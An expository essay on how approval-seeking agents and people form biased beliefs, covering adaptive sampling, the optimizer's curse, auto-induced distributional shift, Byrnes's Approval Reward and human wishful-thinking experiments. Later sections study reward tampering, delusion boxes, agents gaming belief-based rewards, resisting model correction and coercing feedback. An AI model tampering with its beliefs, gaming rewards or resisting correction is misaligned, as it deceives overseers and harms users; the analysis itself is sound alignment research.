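Agents often divide their time among several people or plans. Nie, Tian and colleagues (2018), in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias and How to Correct*, proved that the average result then tends to be too low for every option, including the best one. They assumed that a higher average for an option never makes the agent less likely to pick it, and that the results of an option the agent doesn't pick don't affect which of the others it picks.

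For example, suppose two colleagues each approve of half the agent's designs. The agent shows one design to each, then shows a third to whoever approved, or to the first colleague if their answers match. If the true approval rates are μ₁ and μ₂, the bias in the agent's estimate for the first colleague is

−½ μ₁(1 − μ₁)μ₂

which is −0.0625 here. The bias for the second colleague is the same in this case, so the agent will on average put both approval rates at about 0.44 instead of 0.5.

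Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, object that this result could mislead practitioners, because it applies only when the option and the end date are fixed in advance. They distinguish three ways an agent's choices can depend on its results, and call each optimistic if good results have the following effect.

- In optimistic sampling, good results from an option make the agent try it more often. This biases the average down.
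- In optimistic stopping, good results make the agent stop collecting data sooner. This biases the average up.
- In optimistic choosing, good results make the agent more likely to pick that option as the one whose value it reports or relies on. This also biases the average up.

Each of these signs assumes that the other two decisions don't depend on the results. For an option fixed in advance, Shin and colleagues also derived the size of the bias:

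bias = −Cov(average, N) / E[N]

where N is the number of times the agent tries the option. In the example with two meetings at most, the covariance is 0.375 and the expected number of meetings is 1.5, which gives −0.25 again.

The same formula explains the upward bias from stopping. Suppose a colleague approves of one design in five, and the agent keeps showing her designs until she likes one. A quick success produces a high average from a small sample, so the covariance is negative and the bias positive. The agent's average estimate of her approval rate will be

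0.2 × ln(1/0.2) / (1 − 0.2) ≈ 0.40

or twice the true rate.

When an agent uses its results to decide what to sample, when to stop and which option to report, the net bias in its estimate can be upward or downward. Shin and colleagues studied this bias in lil'UCB, an algorithm for finding the best of several options. It favors promising options, stops when it has tried one of them far more than the rest, and then reports that one. They proved that the net bias in its average for the reported option is always upward, even though the sampling pushes the average down.

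These results help to show which way each of the four indirect routes pushes beliefs, at least for an agent that takes plain averages:

- **Choice of action.** Returning to people who approved pushes estimates down, though the agent may still overrate the person it finally settles on.
- **Information seeking.** The direction depends on what good news leads the agent to do. An investor who checks a stock more often after a gain will correct good impressions faster than bad ones, which pushes the estimate down. An agent that asks around until somebody praises its work pushes its estimate up.
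- **Choice of what to think about.** Thinking usually pushes estimates up, because the agent tends to stop at a welcome explanation, as it did with its reviewers, or to pick the best-looking of several plans.
- **Attention.** Watching a source more closely because it has paid off works like optimistic sampling and pushes estimates down. Giving more weight to each good outcome pushes them up, as in the earlier formula for attention.

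### Colleagues who seem to disapprove

Denrell's *Why Most People Disapprove of Me* (2005) applies the hot stove effect to impressions of other people. Someone who has a bad impression of a person is less likely to keep seeing them, so bad first impressions last longer than good ones. A bad impression is more likely to change if the two have to see each other often. Denrell uses this to explain why people judge those near them more favorably and tend to have negative impressions of members of other groups.

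The article is about impressions in general, but its argument fits approval well, because apparent disapproval is itself the bad experience for an agent that wants approval. After the curt "Thanks, got it", the footbridge agent thinks there is a 0.25 probability that the colleague likes the design. If it stops sending her work, it will never learn that she was running for a train. A colleague at the next desk sees all its designs, so the agent has many chances to correct a bad first impression of her.

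Training the world model on prediction errors doesn't correct the agent's mistaken belief about the distant colleague. The agent registers no errors about this colleague, because it no longer observes anything that could contradict its predictions. The people it still sees mostly approve, as it expects, so it has no evidence that it has misjudged anyone.

### A game about beans

In *Attitude Formation Through Exploration* (2004), Fazio, Eiser and Shook tested whether people make this kind of mistake. In their computer game, BeanFest, 88 students saw beans that differed in shape and number of speckles, and chose whether to eat each one. Eating a good bean added 10 units of energy, and eating a bad one took away 10. Players also lost one unit every turn, so a player who ate nothing would eventually starve. Players saw 36 beans three times each, and learned what a bean did only if they ate it.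 No simple rule separated good beans from bad, but similar-looking beans tended to have the same value.

Afterwards, the players judged beans as good or bad without feedback. They classified 77% of the bad beans correctly, but only 61% of the good ones. So they called about 58% of the beans bad, when half were.

Fazio and colleagues tested whether people learn bad beans better than good ones because they pay more attention to losses and remember them better. In their experiment, 208 students played for points. Half found out a bean's value only if they accepted it, while the other half also saw how many points each rejected bean would have won or lost. Only the first group learned the bad beans better than the good ones. It made no difference whether the instructions emphasized winning points or not losing them. If extra attention to losses had caused the gap, it should have appeared with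 full feedback too.

Further experiments changed how willing people were to take risks. In one, some players got +10 for good beans and −2 for bad ones, while others got +2 and −10. The first group accepted beans on 73% of turns, compared with 63% for the second, and had a smaller gap in learning. In a follow-up, *Attitude learning through exploration* (Eiser, Shook and Fazio, 2007), 90 students received advice supposedly from an earlier player. The gap disappeared among those who were told to eat lots of beans and did so.

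These experiments are good evidence that avoidance keeps people from learning what is good, but weaker evidence that it gives them false beliefs. The players had to answer "good" or "bad", and the instructions described a bad bean as one they would not eat. Someone with no idea about a bean might call it bad out of caution, and players who had avoided more beans would be unsure more often. Asking for probabilities would have separated ignorance from false confidence. Fazio and colleagues also found that players tended to call new beans bad even when they had received full feedback on the others, a bias that avoidance doesn't explain.

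### The optimizer's curse

Avoidance leaves pessimistic mistakes uncorrected, but an agent that compares plans before acting tends to be too optimistic about the plan it chooses. Suppose the footbridge agent considers three ways of presenting its design. All three would earn a reward of 0, and its estimate of each contains an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is unbiased, but the agent picks the plan with the highest one. The highest of three such errors averages 0.85, so on average the agent expects a reward of 0.85 and gets 0.

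Smith and Winkler named this the optimizer's curse in 2006. It is weaker when the plans' true values differ, because the plan with the highest estimate then tends to be the best plan rather than one with a lucky estimate. *Correction to “The Optimizer's Curse”* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives the figures below for three plans whose true values are spaced apart by different amounts.

| Gap between true values | Average disappointment | Chance of picking the best plan |
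|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

Because of an error, their original simulation gave too low a figure for the disappointment at a gap of 1 (0.22), so the curse is considerably more persistent than they first reported. An agent can usually make the right choice and still expect too much from it.

The curse also grows with the number of options. If ten plans are all worth 0, the highest estimate among them is about 1.5, and with a thousand plans it is about 3.2. *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (2026) describes the same inflation when someone tests several treatments on the same patients, or several machine learning models on the same data, and selects the one that scores best.

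A Bayesian agent avoids the disappointment by allowing for the error in its estimates. If the true values of plans also vary around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, the agent should halve every estimate. It will choose the same plan, but on average the plan will be worth what the agent expects.

### Planners and the errors in their models

The optimizer's curse can be severe for a planner with a learned world model, which may compare thousands of plans and choose the one with the highest predicted reward. If the model overestimates the reward of some plans, the planner is likely to choose one of them. Researchers call this model exploitation. One example is Eysenbach and colleagues' agent, which kept trying to walk through a wall.

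Similar plans rely on the same parts of the model, so the errors in a thousand imagined plans aren't independent, and the curse is milder than the figures above suggest. But many planners improve their plans step by step, in whatever direction raises the predicted reward. Such a planner can reach a plan with a large error that random sampling would probably have missed.

Acting on an overrated plan tends to expose the error. If the agent walks into a wall that its model didn't predict, training corrects the model at that spot. The agent may then find another overrated plan, but each failure removes one. Plans that the model underrates don't get corrected, because the agent never carries them out. A planner is therefore likely to be too optimistic about the plans it chooses and too pessimistic about those it rejects.

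Both errors can arise even when reward doesn't change the world model's parameters. The Dreamer programs freeze the world model while the actor trains, but this doesn't prevent either error. Dreamer 4 learned entirely from recordings, so it also couldn't try its plans during training and discover which ones it had overrated. Mete and colleagues added deliberate optimism to DreamerV3, which counters the pessimism about untried actions but could make overrated plans look even better.

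### Making the world easier to predict

A predictor that influences what it predicts can reduce its errors by making the world more predictable, as well as by improving its model. The argument for separation assumes that improving the model is the only way. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, give the example of a program that recommends news articles and is scored on how well it predicts users' clicks. It could improve its score by learning what users like, or by driving away users whose tastes are hard to predict. The paper's term for a change that an algorithm causes in its own future inputs is auto-induced distributional shift.

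They built a simple test to see when a program would do this. At each step, the program predicts two random numbers that each average 0, and its loss is the squared error, so the best prediction for each is 0. However, if the program predicts more than 0.5 for one number, the other will have no randomness at the next step.

Suppose both numbers normally have a variance of 1. A program that always predicts 0 has an average total error of 1 + 1 = 2 per step. One that always predicts just over 0.5 for the controlling number can predict the other number perfectly, so its average total error is about 0.25 + 1 = 1.25. The second program has a lower error because it makes an unjustified prediction.

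Ordinary training doesn't teach a program this strategy. If y is a number's actual value and ŷ is the program's prediction, the gradient of the squared error is 2(ŷ − y). Because y averages 0, the gradient averages 2ŷ, which pushes the prediction toward 0. The benefit of a false prediction comes at the next step, so the gradient for the present step doesn't include it. Krueger and colleagues say that the incentive is present but hidden from the learner. In their experiments, programs trained in the ordinary way almost never acted on it.

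That changed when they added population-based training, in which many copies of a program learn in parallel. At regular intervals, the method replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20% and randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate. A program that happened to predict more than 0.5 had an easier time afterwards, scored well and was more likely to be copied. With large populations, the programs often learned to make the false prediction, although the loss was the same as before. (Researchers who study performative prediction, the general problem of predictions that affect their targets, make a related distinction. Predicting 0 is stable, because it is the best response to the data it produces, but it isn't optimal once the prediction's influence counts.)

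In a second test, an agent repeatedly chose whether to cooperate with its own future self. Cooperating lost the agent half a point in the current round and gained it one point in the next. The agent was supposed to maximize only its points in the current round, so it should never have cooperated. It didn't under ordinary training, but population-based training often led it to cooperate.

Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, can also reveal such an incentive without an outer layer of selection. Krueger and colleagues set it to count only immediate reward, but in three of five runs the agent went on cooperating 80% to 90% of the time. The agent usually repeated its previous action, so it mostly saw the rewards for cooperating after cooperating (0) and defecting after defecting (−½). It had too few examples of the other combinations to learn that defecting always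 gave a higher immediate reward.

They proposed a remedy called context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step. If a learner makes its environment more predictable, the next learner to arrive gets the benefit, so the first gains no advantage in the selection. Context swapping reduced the unwanted behavior to nearly normal levels in both tests, although with ten learners and very frequent selection the agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

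It didn't work well in a more realistic simulation of news recommendation, where showing users an article made them more interested in its topic, and users who disliked what they saw became less likely to return. Population-based training made the program more accurate, but it also changed the users' interests faster and further. In most runs, one type of user dominated the audience after a few hundred steps. When programs of equal accuracy were compared, those trained with population-based training caused more change only if their accuracy was above 60%, which suggests that less accurate programs couldn't exploit their influence.

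Krueger and colleagues' simulation shows that some of a predictor's accuracy may come from changes it has caused. They built the influence on users into the simulation, so it can't show how strongly real recommendations change people. If selection favored the footbridge agent for predicting replies well, the agent might send all its work to a colleague who answers everything with "Thanks, got it". It would then predict her replies very accurately but learn nothing about the bridge from them.

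## When the reward is read from beliefs about approval

The footbridge agent would get more reward if its estimate of the colleague's opinion rose, even if her opinion stayed the same. Training on prediction errors won't raise the estimate just because a higher one brings more reward. But the agent also thinks and plans, so it might find another way to raise it, perhaps by tampering with the world model.

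### How a thought can trigger reward

In 2025, Byrnes described Approval Reward as one of several social drives. A person gets positive reward when someone they like or admire seems to feel good about them, and negative reward when the other seems to feel bad about them. The reward is strongest when the two are together and paying attention to each other, and it grows with how important the other person seems.

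A person can feel rewarded by someone's approval even when that someone isn't there. In *Social drives 1* (2025), Byrnes imagines someone puzzling over a remark that an important person made an hour ago, then realizing that it was a compliment. The reward comes at that moment, although the listener has seen and heard nothing new.

Byrnes uses spiders to explain how this could work. Genes can build a circuit that detects a big spider in view, but not one that directly detects a good reason to think there is a spider behind the sofa. If only the sight of a spider were unpleasant, people could solve the problem by closing their eyes. He therefore proposes that the brain has predictors that learn, over a lifetime, which concepts go with an innate reaction, and can then trigger the reaction themselves. *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024) applies the idea to people, proposing that faces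 and voices train the predictors, and that just thinking of a friend can afterwards trigger the same circuits. As far as Byrnes knows, nobody has yet found the neurons that would do this for approval.

If he is right, a person can't escape the reward or punishment by looking away, but the reward or punishment depends on what they believe, and that belief may be false.

### Imagined praise and expected praise

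Imagining a friend's admiration also triggers some Approval Reward. Byrnes calls this a faint echo of the reward for impressing someone in person, but it is available at any moment and takes no work. He wouldn't be surprised if a typical person turned their attention to how they look from outside 10,000 times a day, often without noticing. If each of these moments were worth a thousandth of a real compliment, they would add up to ten compliments a day. Byrnes himself feels an urge to reread his blog posts after someone he respects has praised them. He thinks that as he rereads, he is imagining that person reading each paragraph and liking it.

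Byrnes guessed this number and has no measurements to support it. Even if it is right, an agent can enjoy imagining approval without expecting it, as in the earlier daydream about Monday's meeting.

To keep the two apart, the world model must not learn from imagined scenes as if they had happened. Byrnes suggests in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* that when people remember or imagine a sight, they use their visual models without training them, because the learning rate falls to zero or almost zero.

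Even a learning rate of almost zero could matter a great deal if the agent daydreams often. Suppose each real "well done" moved the agent's belief 1% of the way toward certainty, and each imagined one did the same. After 100 daydreams, a belief of 0.25 would have risen to 0.73. If each daydream had only a hundredth of that effect, 100 of them would raise the belief to just 0.26, but 10,000 would raise it to 0.72. In practice, a person's daydreams concern many people and subjects, and real replies would pull the belief back down. Still, if daydreams are as frequent as Byrnes describes, the learning rate would have to be very close to zero to protect the belief.

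People sometimes seem to treat imagined scenes as evidence. In *Imagination Inflation*, Garry, Manning and colleagues (1996) asked people to imagine childhood events that they had said probably never happened to them, such as breaking a window with their hand. Imagining an event tended to make people more confident that it had happened. However, some of them may have recovered real memories, and the experiment concerned beliefs about the past rather than about other people's opinions.

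### Flattering self-images

People's descriptions of themselves tend to match what their friends admire. Byrnes used to explain this by motivated reasoning, in which people find reasons to think they have an admirable character because they would like to have one. He now rejects that explanation for self-images, though he still thinks motivated reasoning is common elsewhere. He also rejects the theory that people evolved a special instinct for self-deception.

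Byrnes's alternative begins by distinguishing the thought of a thing from the thought of oneself doing it. Thinking of oneself as a person who reads in bed, unlike thinking of a good book, is partly about how that person looks to others, so Approval Reward strongly influences the thought's valence. Byrnes thinks people regard a desire as truly their own when it seems good in this second kind of thought, and otherwise as an urge that happens to them.

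Suppose someone likes both reading in bed and walking alone. If their friends admire walkers and look down on readers, they will say that they love walking but skipped it today because they are addicted to a silly book. Among bookish friends, they would say that restlessness had kept them from reading. They flatter themselves by choosing which desire to claim as their own, but that choice isn't a probability estimate, so they can still be right about how often they read and walk.

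One can test this account by asking people to predict their behavior. Someone who merely disowns the reading should still predict correctly that they will read tomorrow. Epley and Dunning (2000), in *Feeling "Holier Than Thou"*, asked students whether they would buy a flower in a coming charity sale. About 83% said they would, and the students expected 56% of their peers to, but only 43% bought one. Byrnes's account of self-images doesn't explain why the students were much too optimistic about their own generosity. However, people know their own good intentions better than other people's and may give them too much weight when predicting their own behavior, so the error may not come from wanting to be generous.

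### Whether a planner would corrupt its own beliefs

Suppose an agent's reward equals the probability it gives to the colleague's approval. It thinks there is a 0.6 probability that she would approve if it revised the bridge. If the agent understood its own workings, it might consider the more drastic option of editing its world model to output 0.99 whatever she thinks, which would leave the real chance of her approval at 0.25.

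Which plan looks better depends on how the agent evaluates them. If it predicts the reward signal it will receive, the edit is worth 0.99 and the revision 0.6, so it should edit itself. If it uses its present world model to estimate how likely approval would be under each plan, the edit is worth only 0.25, because that model predicts that the future 0.99 would come from the edit and not from the colleague.

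Byrnes expects a planner of the second kind. In *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like [model-based RL] AGI* (2023), he says he thinks an AI that wants humans to flourish wouldn't make itself falsely believe that they were flourishing. He compares it to someone who loves the moon and learns that a villain is threatening to blow it up. That person wouldn't make themselves believe that "the moon" was a paper circle taped to their ceiling, because they would judge the plan by what they value now, and it wouldn't protect the moon. A reader replied that humans deceive themselves in this way all the time.

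Both can be right, because people also learn from rewards they never planned to get. Suppose the footbridge agent rereads the colleague's email, and the kind word briefly makes approval seem more likely. The thought of rereading starts with a valence of 0, each rereading brings a reward of 0.3, and each reward moves the valence a tenth of the way toward 0.3. After ten rereadings the valence is about 0.2, and the agent has acquired a comforting habit without deciding to deceive itself.

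Foresight can help if the agent uses it before it forms a habit of rereading. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), Byrnes says he has never smoked because he doesn't want to become addicted. An agent that foresaw the habit could likewise refuse to start. Once the habit has formed, the agent's values include a liking for the comfort, so judging plans by those values protects it less.

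### The delusion box

The same problem arises for artificial agents that get reward from what they observe. Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, imagined a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent replace its observations with any others it likes. They argued that several kinds of agent, including one that maximizes reward, would use the box to show themselves the observations they valued most. An agent that sought knowledge would not, because it could learn nothing from observations it had chosen itself.

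Bill Hibbard's 2012 remedy was to compute reward from the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its observations. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues analyze the proposal in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, using a small grid in which an agent gets reward for diamonds it sees in a goal area. The agent can also stick pictures of diamonds to its camera. If reward depends on the camera image, the agent gets the most reward by covering its view with fake diamonds and then walking to the goal.

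When the reward is read from the agent's beliefs, the pictures of diamonds need not increase it. The fakes all disappear if the agent tries to add a fifth, and a model trained to predict future observations must predict what the agent would then see, so training favors keeping track of where the real diamonds are. Similarly, the footbridge agent could send itself a glowing email in the colleague's name, but if its world model correctly represented who wrote the email, the email would not change the model's estimate of her opinion.

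An agent whose reward depends on its beliefs might tamper with those beliefs. Everitt and colleagues examine two kinds of agent, which differ in how they plan for changes to themselves. Both evaluate possible futures by the belief states their current model would produce.

- A TI-considering agent takes into account that its future self will act on whatever model it has by then. ("TI" stands for time-inconsistency, a conflict between what an agent wants now and what it will pursue later.)
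- A TI-ignoring agent plans as if its present model would go on choosing its actions.

Suppose the reward function reads the first number in the belief state as the probability of approval, and further training would swap that number with the second, the probability of disapproval. The future agent would then seek disapproval. A TI-considering agent can foresee this and has a reason to prevent the training. A TI-ignoring agent has no such reason, because it doesn't take the change in its future behavior into account.

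Everitt and colleagues state these results as two claims. Claim 8 is that a TI-considering agent may have an instrumental goal of preserving its predictive model, because doing so could lead to more reward. Claim 9 is that a TI-ignoring agent has no instrumental goal of influencing its predictive model. The claims differ in strength because both come from diagrams of what can cause what. If no chain of causes leads from an action through the model to the reward, the agent has no incentive to change the model, but if there is such a chain, the incentive may or may not exist.

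Claim 8 describes a danger even for an agent that wants accurate beliefs rather than flattering ones. The agent might resist a correction that would improve its model, because the correction could also change what its future self pursues.

Both claims assume that the reward function is fixed and that the predictive model is private, meaning that neither the model nor its beliefs directly affect the outside world. Claim 9 also requires the agent to plan as if its future selves won't use changes in the model as clues about the world.

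The assumption that the agent's beliefs are private is doubtful when the agent is seeking approval. The colleague may like designers who seem sure of themselves, and if the agent can't hide its doubts, raising its own confidence could actually win her approval. The false belief would then help cause the approval, so even an agent that judged plans by its present model would have a reason to adopt it.

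### Accurate beliefs that the reward function misreads

Under the assumptions of Claim 9, the agent has no reason to corrupt its model. But Everitt and colleagues point out that it may still game the reward function by getting into belief states that the function misinterprets. For example, the agent might correctly believe that a colleague praises everybody and probably dislikes the bridge. If the reward function registers only the belief that she praised the bridge, the agent receives the full reward and will wrongly keep going back to her, even though its beliefs are accurate.

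Byrnes describes what may be a human case. An 8-year-old begs him to watch the end of a video game. Byrnes says he doesn't care whether the boy wins, finally watches, says again that he doesn't care, and leaves. The boy beams and thanks him. (The conversation is made up, but Byrnes says he knows a child like this.) In 2025 he attributed the boy's pleasure partly to a mistaken belief, since people assume by default that others feel as they would in the same situation. He now leans toward a different explanation, in which the child's own excitement gets mixed into the reward signal through some interaction between thoughts. In that case, the boy could know that Byrnes is bored and still enjoy his attention as if Byrnes weren't bored.

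A belief-based reward also requires the agent to have beliefs about the right thing. According to Everitt and colleagues, training a model to predict observations encourages it to represent progress on a task only if some possible observation would reveal that progress. If the colleague will answer "Thanks, got it" to every design and never act on her opinion, the agent can predict everything it will observe without representing that opinion. The reward could then be based only on the agent's beliefs about her polite reply.

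### Whether the learned reactions should keep changing

In Byrnes's account of the brain, the predictors that trigger Approval Reward act as such a reward function, since they compute reward from the world model's concepts. But these predictors also learn, and in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026) he describes a dilemma about whether they should keep learning in an AI built on this plan.

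The agent's approval predictors are trained on a stand-in for real approval, such as a smile or a warm voice, and in new situations that signal can occur without the approval. If the footbridge agent finds that the colleague smiles whenever anyone compliments her, its predictors will learn to treat that smile as approval of the agent. A more powerful agent would have more ways to produce the signal. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes gives the example of an AI that kidnaps people's families to force them to give it positive feedback.

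Suppose the predictors stop learning after a while. The world model still has to learn, so the concepts that the predictors read will gradually change. For example, a thank-you note from a colleague might have meant that she had taken some trouble, until her office began sending such notes automatically. The world model learns about the new system and stops treating the notes as evidence of her effort, but the predictors were trained on the old meaning and may keep rewarding the agent for each note.

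Human brains may avoid the worst of both problems by learning selectively. Byrnes thinks they update some social reactions only while other people are present. He considers an imaginary offer to destroy a distant planet of happy aliens in exchange for a small bubble tea for his spouse. Nobody would find out, but he would refuse, because the thought of the aliens' suffering is itself unpleasant. If his brain kept updating that reaction in the aliens' absence, the reaction might fade, since he would never see a face or hear a voice that confirmed it.

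A reaction that resists unlearning can also be a burden. Someone who is terrified of spiders may meet thousands of harmless ones without becoming calmer, because the fear itself is the signal that fear was appropriate. Similarly, an agent that a reviewer once humiliated might correctly expect most reviewers to be kind but still dread them all, and the dread would affect whom it asked.

Byrnes says both sides of the dilemma feel unacceptable. He leans toward continued learning, partly because people already live that way, and he hopes that an AI with foresight would protect the values it considered important. He thinks that keeping the AI away from new technology would delay only some of the trouble, because thinking hard about philosophy could change its concepts just as severely.

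### How much people think others like them

After talking with someone new, people tend to underestimate how much that person likes them. If they could believe in approval whenever believing felt good, they should overestimate it. In *The Liking Gap in Conversations*, Boothby, Cooney and colleagues (2018) had strangers talk in pairs, then rate how much they liked their partner and how much they thought their partner liked them. On average, their guesses were too low. The same gap appeared among members of the public at a workshop and among first-year students who lived together. Among the students, it lasted for several months.

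Avoidance of people who seem to disapprove can't explain a gap that appears right after a first conversation. Attention is a better candidate. Observers who watched the conversations could see signs of liking that the participants missed, apparently because the participants were worrying about what they had said. Suppose 80% of the moments in a conversation go well, but an anxious speaker gives each awkward moment three times the weight of a good one. By the earlier formula for attention, they will come away thinking that the share was

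0.8 / (0.8 + 3 × 0.2) ≈ 0.57

The ratings aren't a perfect measure of belief. Some people may have been too modest to report that they had made a good impression, and others may have rated their partners generously. But neither would explain why observers noticed signs that the participants missed.

Plenty of evidence shows that people flatter themselves in other ways. Zell, Strickhouser and colleagues (2020) combined studies of more than 950,000 people in *The Better-Than-Average Effect in Comparative Self-Evaluation*, and found that people strongly tend to rate themselves above the average person. But these ratings mostly concern a person's own abilities and character, and each person can define a vague quality such as good judgment in a way that suits them. Approval Reward would give people a more direct motive to overestimate how favorably others feel about them.

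In *Knowing Your Place* (2006), Cameron Anderson, Srivastava and colleagues compared how much status people thought they had in a group with how much the other members gave them. People were highly accurate, and if anything underestimated their status. Those who overestimated it were also less accepted by the group. The researchers think people avoid overrating themselves because doing so can make the group less accepting of them, although people whom a group dislikes might also be worse at judging their status. The footbridge agent would enjoy believing that the colleague admired it, but if the researchers are right, acting on that belief could make her like it less.

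## What experiments on human wishful thinking show

In everyday life, people choose much of their own evidence, but an experimenter can prevent most of this by giving them good or bad news they didn't choose. If their beliefs are still biased toward what they want, the cause is something that happens after the news arrives. Reward might distort the update itself, as in the direct route, or it might influence what people attend to, think about and remember.

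### A benchmark for good and bad news

In 2011, Sharot, Korn and Dolan published an experiment that many later studies have copied or criticized. *The effect of induced optimism on the optimistic update bias* describes a version of it with 40 life events. Participants estimate their own chance of experiencing each event, learn how often it happens to an average person in similar circumstances, and later estimate their own chance again. If someone says 40% for an unpleasant event and learns that the average is 30%, the experimenters count this as good news.

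Sharot and colleagues found that people changed their estimates more after good news than after bad, a pattern called asymmetric updating. For example, people who learn that card fraud is less common than they thought adjust their estimates more than people who learn that it is more common, according to *There is no belief update bias for neutral events*.

But a rational person wouldn't necessarily change their estimate by the same amount in both cases. The average describes other people, and someone who has no car can ignore the average risk of car theft. Kuzmanovic and Rigoux (2017), in *Valence-Dependent Belief Updating*, used a benchmark from Shah and colleagues that allows for this. Let E be a person's estimate of their own risk and B their estimate of the average risk. The effect of what they know about themselves is then

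LR = [E / (1 − E)] / [B / (1 − B)]

When the person learns the true average T, they should keep this ratio and replace B with T:

new estimate = (T × LR) / (T × LR + 1 − T)

Suppose two people both think that 30% of drivers have a car stolen at some point. One parks in a garage and puts their own risk at 20%, while the other parks on the street and puts theirs at 40%. The table shows how much each should change their estimate on learning that the average is 10 points lower or higher than they thought.

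| Own estimate | Average is 20% (good news) | Average is 40% (bad news) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | falls by 7.3 points | rises by 8.0 points |
| 40% | falls by 12.0 points | rises by 10.9 points |

The person who parks on the street should change their estimate more after good news, and an experimenter who expected equal changes would mistake this for optimism.

### The dispute over asymmetric updating

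Shah and colleagues argued in 2016 that such mistakes could explain the original finding. According to Discover Magazine's *The Myth of the Optimism Bias?*, they thought that even perfectly rational people would look optimistic in these experiments, because unpleasant events tend to be uncommon.

The experimenters could also misclassify the news. Suppose the driver with the garage learns that the average risk is 25%. The original method counts this as bad news because it is higher than the driver's estimate of their own risk, 20%. But it is lower than the 30% they had expected for the average, so they should lower their own estimate to about 16%. The experimenters would then record them as moving the wrong way after bad news.

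Garrett and Sharot (2017), in *Optimistic update bias holds firm*, replied that only a few trials are misclassified in this way. The asymmetry remained in studies that also asked people to estimate the average and classified the news by comparing it with that estimate.

Kuzmanovic and Rigoux also asked for both estimates. Their 27 participants considered 80 unpleasant events, such as cancer and car theft. The researchers invented the averages they showed participants, so that good and bad news would differ from participants' expectations by similar amounts, about 13 or 14 points. Participants lowered their estimates by an average of 7.5 points after good news and raised them by 6.5 after bad news. The benchmark changes were 11.0 and 12.0 points, so participants made 68% of the warranted change after good news but only 54% after bad news.

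A simpler model fitted the answers better than one based on the benchmark:

change = learning rate × error × (1 − d)

where the error is the gap between the expected and the presented average, and d runs from 0 to 1 according to how different from average the person feels. The learning rate was 0.81 for good news and 0.69 for bad. To get a rough idea of what that difference could do, suppose the footbridge agent gave its colleague's approvals and disapprovals weights in the same proportion. If she approved of one design in five, the earlier formula for attention implies that its belief would settle at 0.23 instead of 0.20.

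The invented averages allow an explanation other than wishful thinking. Their mean was 59% in the bad-news trials and 34% in the good-news trials. A person might reasonably doubt that 59% of people like them will suffer a particular misfortune. None of the participants doubted the figures in general, but 60% said that some had seemed odd.

If people update asymmetrically to reach conclusions they like, they shouldn't do so for neutral events. Burton, Harris and colleagues (2022), in *Optimism where there is none*, reported the asymmetry for neutral events too. Garrett and Sharot (2023) reanalyzed that study and concluded that the data don't show the bias. They also ran the original task with neutral events and didn't find it. Their results weaken the objection that the asymmetry also appears for neutral events, but they don't establish that wishful thinking causes it for unpleasant ones.

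Pleasant events provide another test, since learning that one is more common than expected is good news. Garrett and Sharot's 2017 paper reports the asymmetry for both kinds of event. In *Is depression associated with reduced optimistic belief updating?*, people without depression changed their estimates for unpleasant events by 12.5 points after good news and 8.0 after bad, but changed their estimates for pleasant events by 7.8 points after either. People with depression showed no significant asymmetry for either kind of event. However, the study found no clear statistical evidence that the difference between the two groups depended on the kind of event.

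### News about intelligence and money

Experimenters can know how someone ranked on a test and how reliable the feedback about it is, whereas nobody knows a participant's true risk of cancer. Eil and Rao (2011) studied people's beliefs about their intelligence and attractiveness. According to *How Robust Is the Optimistic Update Bias for Estimating Self-Risk*, people adjusted these beliefs when they learned that they had done better than they thought, but responded relatively little to bad news. Möbius and colleagues (2022) found that people changed their beliefs too little after any feedback, especially negative feedback.

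Later experiments often failed to find the asymmetry. Barron (2021) found none in people's beliefs about their chances of winning money, and Coutts (2019) found wishful thinking in only one of three tasks. The economist Florian Zimmermann gave people feedback about an intelligence test and found only weak signs of asymmetry soon afterwards, which is some evidence against the idea that people protect their self-image but not their hopes of a prize.

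Beliefs about intelligence are hard to compare with beliefs about a lottery. *Optimistic belief updating and ex post rationalization* points out that people start with different and often vaguer beliefs about themselves, so ordinary reasoning errors can affect the two differently. The economist Marta Kozakiewicz dealt with this by giving everyone the same intelligence test. One group reported their beliefs after real feedback, and the other reported what they would believe after each possible piece of feedback. The asymmetry was large when the feedback was real. This is some of the better evidence for motivated updating, because both groups reasoned about the same information but only one had received good or bad news.

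A lower learning rate for bad news fits the idea that reward directly affects the update. But reward could also lower the rate indirectly, by leading people to look for reasons why bad news doesn't apply to them. Kuzmanovic and Rigoux mention the theory that people ask whether they can believe good news and whether they must believe bad news. But their participants took an average of 3.2 seconds to give the second estimate after both good and bad news, so they don't seem to have examined bad news for longer. They may have searched for objections quickly, or not at all.

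### Threatened shocks and losses

Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues (2024), in *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking*, tested how fear affects what people see. In the first experiment, 60 people saw a striped patch for 150 milliseconds and said whether it tilted left or right. On each trial, one direction of tilt carried a one-in-three chance of a painful electric shock within the next eight seconds. Participants' answers had no effect on the shock, and they could earn money by being accurate.

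The researchers measured wishful thinking by subtracting people's accuracy on dangerous patterns from their accuracy on safe ones. Someone who always answered "safe" would score 100 points, and an unbiased person would score 0 on average. Three more experiments replaced the shock with a loss of money and varied the task.

| Participants | Task | Threat | Bias in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | One striped patch | Electric shock | 4.1 |
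| 221 | One striped patch | Loss of money | 16.5 |
| 426 | Eight striped patches in a row | Loss of money | 4.3 |
| 407 | More red dots or more blue | Loss of money | 8.5 |

On average, people identified 78.1% of the safe patterns and 69.8% of the dangerous ones. In every experiment, the bias was larger when the patterns were harder to tell apart. In the first experiment, it was about 2 points for the easiest patterns and 8 for the hardest. The bias was also fairly stable within individuals. In the experiments with money, people's bias in one half of the trials correlated at around 0.5 with their bias in the other half.

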